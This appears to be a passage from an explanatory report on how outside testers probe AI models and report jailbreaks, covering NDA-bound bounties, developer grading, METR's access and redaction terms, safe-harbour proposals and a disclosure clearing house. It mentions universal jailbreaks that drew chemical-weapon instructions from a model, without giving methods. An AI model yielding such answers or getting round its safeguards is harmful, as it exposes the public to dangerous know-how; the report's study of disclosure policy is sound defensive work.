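Developers influence what testers examine because they supply the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's work with outside laboratories as open-ended, with testers using their own methods. But by default OpenAI gives them models ready for public release, and adds helpful-only versions or internal information when it considers them necessary.

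For gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its own fine-tuning experiments instead of running new ones, because few other organisations had the equipment. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see where the two sides disagreed.

A developer can also limit a test by changing the product before the testers have finished. UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI updated them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies also don't have to act on what such testers tell them.

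Developers usually grade findings because they receive the reports and define what counts as a violation. Suppose a bookshop offers a reward to anyone who gets its chatbot to name the murderer in a novel. A customer gets it to reveal that the murderer is the only left-handed character. The shop could refuse to pay because the chatbot gave no name, even though anyone who has started the book could identify the murderer from that detail. If the shop hasn't published its rules, the customer has no basis for an appeal.

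A contract usually determines who controls publication. Most testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report can refuse to work with the testers again. But a critical report doesn't always end access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and by August Anthropic had given METR much deeper access to its internal data. One example can't show how other companies would react, or what other testers leave out of their reports for fear of losing access.

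### The case against current reporting channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the most detailed complaint about these powers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. Both therefore know the process well, but they would also benefit from better terms for testers.

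Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly.

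These agreements can also stop researchers from warning other companies. If a jailbreak works on models from three developers, a researcher who submits it to one may not be allowed to tell the other two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the terms legally ambiguous on this point, and that ambiguity is probably enough to deter a cautious researcher.

Their second complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to play down a universal jailbreak. Even FAR.AI, with its many contacts, finds that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate how often developers grade a flaw too low, and the NDAs would make that hard to do because outsiders would need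 to see the rejected reports.

Other companies often have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have, which cover conventional problems such as access to other users' accounts. The pattern extends beyond the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure policy, and that jailbreaks were among the problems the rest most often excluded.

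Google prefers to collect reports of jailbreaks through its products because, it says, fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Google is right that no single repair will end jailbreaks, but reports of particular ones are still worth accepting. Anthropic, for example, trained a classifier against Amazon's method in less than three weeks.

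Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's alternative. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in the user's country. Neither option lets the user describe how they got the answer, which engineers would need to know to block the method. Google doesn't acknowledge the thumbs-down or promise to act on the form.

SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher who gets only an automated reply can't tell whether someone read the message and fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly from fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue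 for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence.

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it created after the government restricted the model, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why researchers get better terms for cyber jailbreaks than for biological ones. There may also be a practical reason, since software owners can fix a vulnerability that a model reveals, but no comparable fix exists for instructions for making a biological weapon. That would justify keeping the instructions secret, but not forbidding researchers to mention that a jailbreak existed.

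Strict terms may also lead researchers to sell jailbreaks elsewhere or not take part. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one said it deterred them from taking part despite their interest in the subject. Forum comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, but if a bounty's terms discourage good attackers, finding nothing is weaker evidence that the system is secure.

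### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons for keeping some results secret. If a tester publishes a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it, anyone can use it. The harmful answers it drew from the model may remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the flaw. UK AISI, which has no product to protect, withheld the code for its own automated attack for similar reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks openly.

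Confidentiality also makes access easier to grant. OpenAI has testers sign NDAs so that it can show them information it doesn't publish. If a company expected its classifier's error rates to become public, it would probably stop sharing them, and testers would have to guess them again.

However, these reasons don't apply equally to everything a tester learns, and some apply for longer than others. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on 1 March, after 30 hours of work, and the developer blocks it on 20 March. The model's answers should stay secret indefinitely. The exact prompts should stay secret at least until 20 March, and longer if they still work on other companies' models. But after the fix, publishing that the jailbreak existed, took 30 hours to find and stayed open for 19 days would help attackers little and would teach customers and governments a good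 deal about the developer's safeguards. An NDA that covers all findings prevents the tester from publishing even those facts.

### The terms testers have accepted

The published terms of several arrangements show how much the balance of control between developers and testers can vary. METR's work in the table was about risks from companies' own use of AI and the speed of their research, not jailbreaks, but security testers could ask for the same terms.

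| Arrangement | What the testers received | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's contracts for tests before release, described in November 2025 | Early models, in some cases without safeguards or with the chain of thought | OpenAI reviews and approves publications |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public information | Companies approved the release of their non-public information, but not the report |
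| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Tools and offices much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories |

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but one of the contract excerpts it released requires testers to get written approval before they publish anything from their work, and doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. The full contracts may include such limits. Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it couldn't have described these restrictions if OpenAI hadn't published them.

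One of the less restrictive excerpts ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, though not for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions of the technology that OpenAI has publicly released. Under those terms, a tester could wait for the launch, repeat an attack on the public product and publish the result. They couldn't do this for a flaw that existed only in the prototype, even if it showed something important about how the developer works.

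OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review, so outside assessors can get approval. But readers can't tell from this list how many other reports OpenAI refused, or what the assessors removed from the approved ones beforehand. OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This rules out a direct reward for favourable findings, but a firm that relies on such work may still have an incentive to please OpenAI in order to get another contract.

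METR avoids that pressure because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It negotiated stronger terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could release. The companies had no right to approve the public report on the industry, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

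Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also leave the project without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public report could therefore have looked the same. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers also relied on METR to decide which redactions mattered.

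METR was unusually open about informal pressure. It wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable, and METR stands by its conclusions, but they show that testers with the right to publish can still hold back because they want to be invited again.

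METR assessed Anthropic's research speed over about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

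Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the company's progress were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

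That drawback is considerable here because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have interpreted it differently. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much the company's progress was speeding up.

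Anthropic has promised narrower redactions for the six METR researchers who now work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the material Anthropic can remove. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the November assessment, so the heavy redactions in that assessment don't show how Anthropic will apply the newer terms.

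Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only organisation at the top level, which Anthropic compares to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't choose its regulator or remove its examiners.

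### Testing without an invitation

People can avoid these restrictions by testing a public product as ordinary customers, but they take other risks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that the terms of service of popular AI systems forbade much of the research that exposes jailbreaks. A company could close a researcher's account for breaking the terms, or sue.

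Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. In their example, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely reproduce existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The artist had to pay for each new account and soon lost hundreds of dollars.

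The legal risk is harder to measure. In the United States, a company could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against getting around technical protections. It isn't clear how these laws apply to someone who types an unusual request into a chatbot. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

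Such risks can affect research even if companies rarely act on them. Longpre et al. reported, from their own experience and discussions with colleagues, that researchers sometimes chose less important problems to avoid trouble. Many studied Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account. The sample was informal and left out anyone the risks had deterred from the field altogether.

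Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did.

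A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and the proposal offers two ways to deal with this. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts, or an appeals process could examine a researcher's conduct after a suspension. A criminal who broke the rules and later claimed good intentions would not be protected. Longpre and colleagues also argued that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

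Vetted accounts would have a cost for the tests themselves. As in UK AISI's tests, the results would leave out the effect of bans.

Companies have adopted only part of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on safety, although the scope of the protection remained somewhat unclear. A year later, Longpre said in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers who found AI flaws outside traditional software security still had no safe harbour. They tended to tell nobody, email a single company or post on social media. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought researchers might not feel safe reporting jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer protection.

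### What software security can offer

Most proposed reforms borrow from coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. In September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examined how well this approach suits AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought bounties for finding ways around safeguards could help in much the same way as disclosure programmes help with ordinary software.

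Their argument fits AI best at the reporting stage. Software and AI models both have flaws that their makers miss and outsiders find after release, so both kinds of company need somewhere to receive reports and people to assess them. A bounty does little good if nobody has time to reproduce the jailbreaks it brings in. The two bodies proposed principles for bounties and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on UK AISI's experience as a judge of Gray Swan's competition. Professional Security reported that they also warned that companies might mishandle reports without certain basics in place first.

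Deciding whether a company has fixed a flaw is harder for AI systems than for conventional software, where an engineer can often correct the faulty code and confirm that the attack no longer works. Retraining a classifier might reduce a jailbreak's success rate from four attempts in ten to one in a hundred, or it might block the original wording but miss a close variation. The company and the researcher therefore need to agree on a test. For example, they might consider the flaw fixed once the original attack and 50 reworded versions have each failed 100 times.

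A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, some of which nobody can repair. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies they already have. Publishing the jailbreak after 90 days would expose those copies to attack no matter how quickly the other companies had acted.

### Embargoes, public rules and a clearing house

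Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that would require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let them describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. If one company blocked a jailbreak in two days, another took 60, and a third had done nothing after 90, the researcher could report this publicly without revealing the method. The third company therefore couldn't keep the problem quiet by failing to fix it.

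A time limit mainly affects the power to publish. To make grading fairer, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to judge whether a jailbreak is severe. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks. The developer would still apply the rules, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

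One proposal is to eventually set up an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year. It would check who the researchers were, grade their findings, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund supplied by the companies. It would also report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Companies already have an agreement to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but outsiders don't know how much they use it.

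A clearing house would move more power away from developers than the other reforms would, but it would have drawbacks. Its collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract thieves. If developers funded it voluntarily, they could threaten to stop, much as they can now withdraw a tester's access. Since it would handle flaws in released products, it wouldn't help invited testers who find a flaw in a prototype and can't get permission to publish.

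The model for such a body is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. It resembles the plan Longpre described in 2025, in which a researcher would fill in one standard form and every affected company would receive the report. Researchers who use FLARE-AI don't have to find the right contact at each company, but the tool can't make a company reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.
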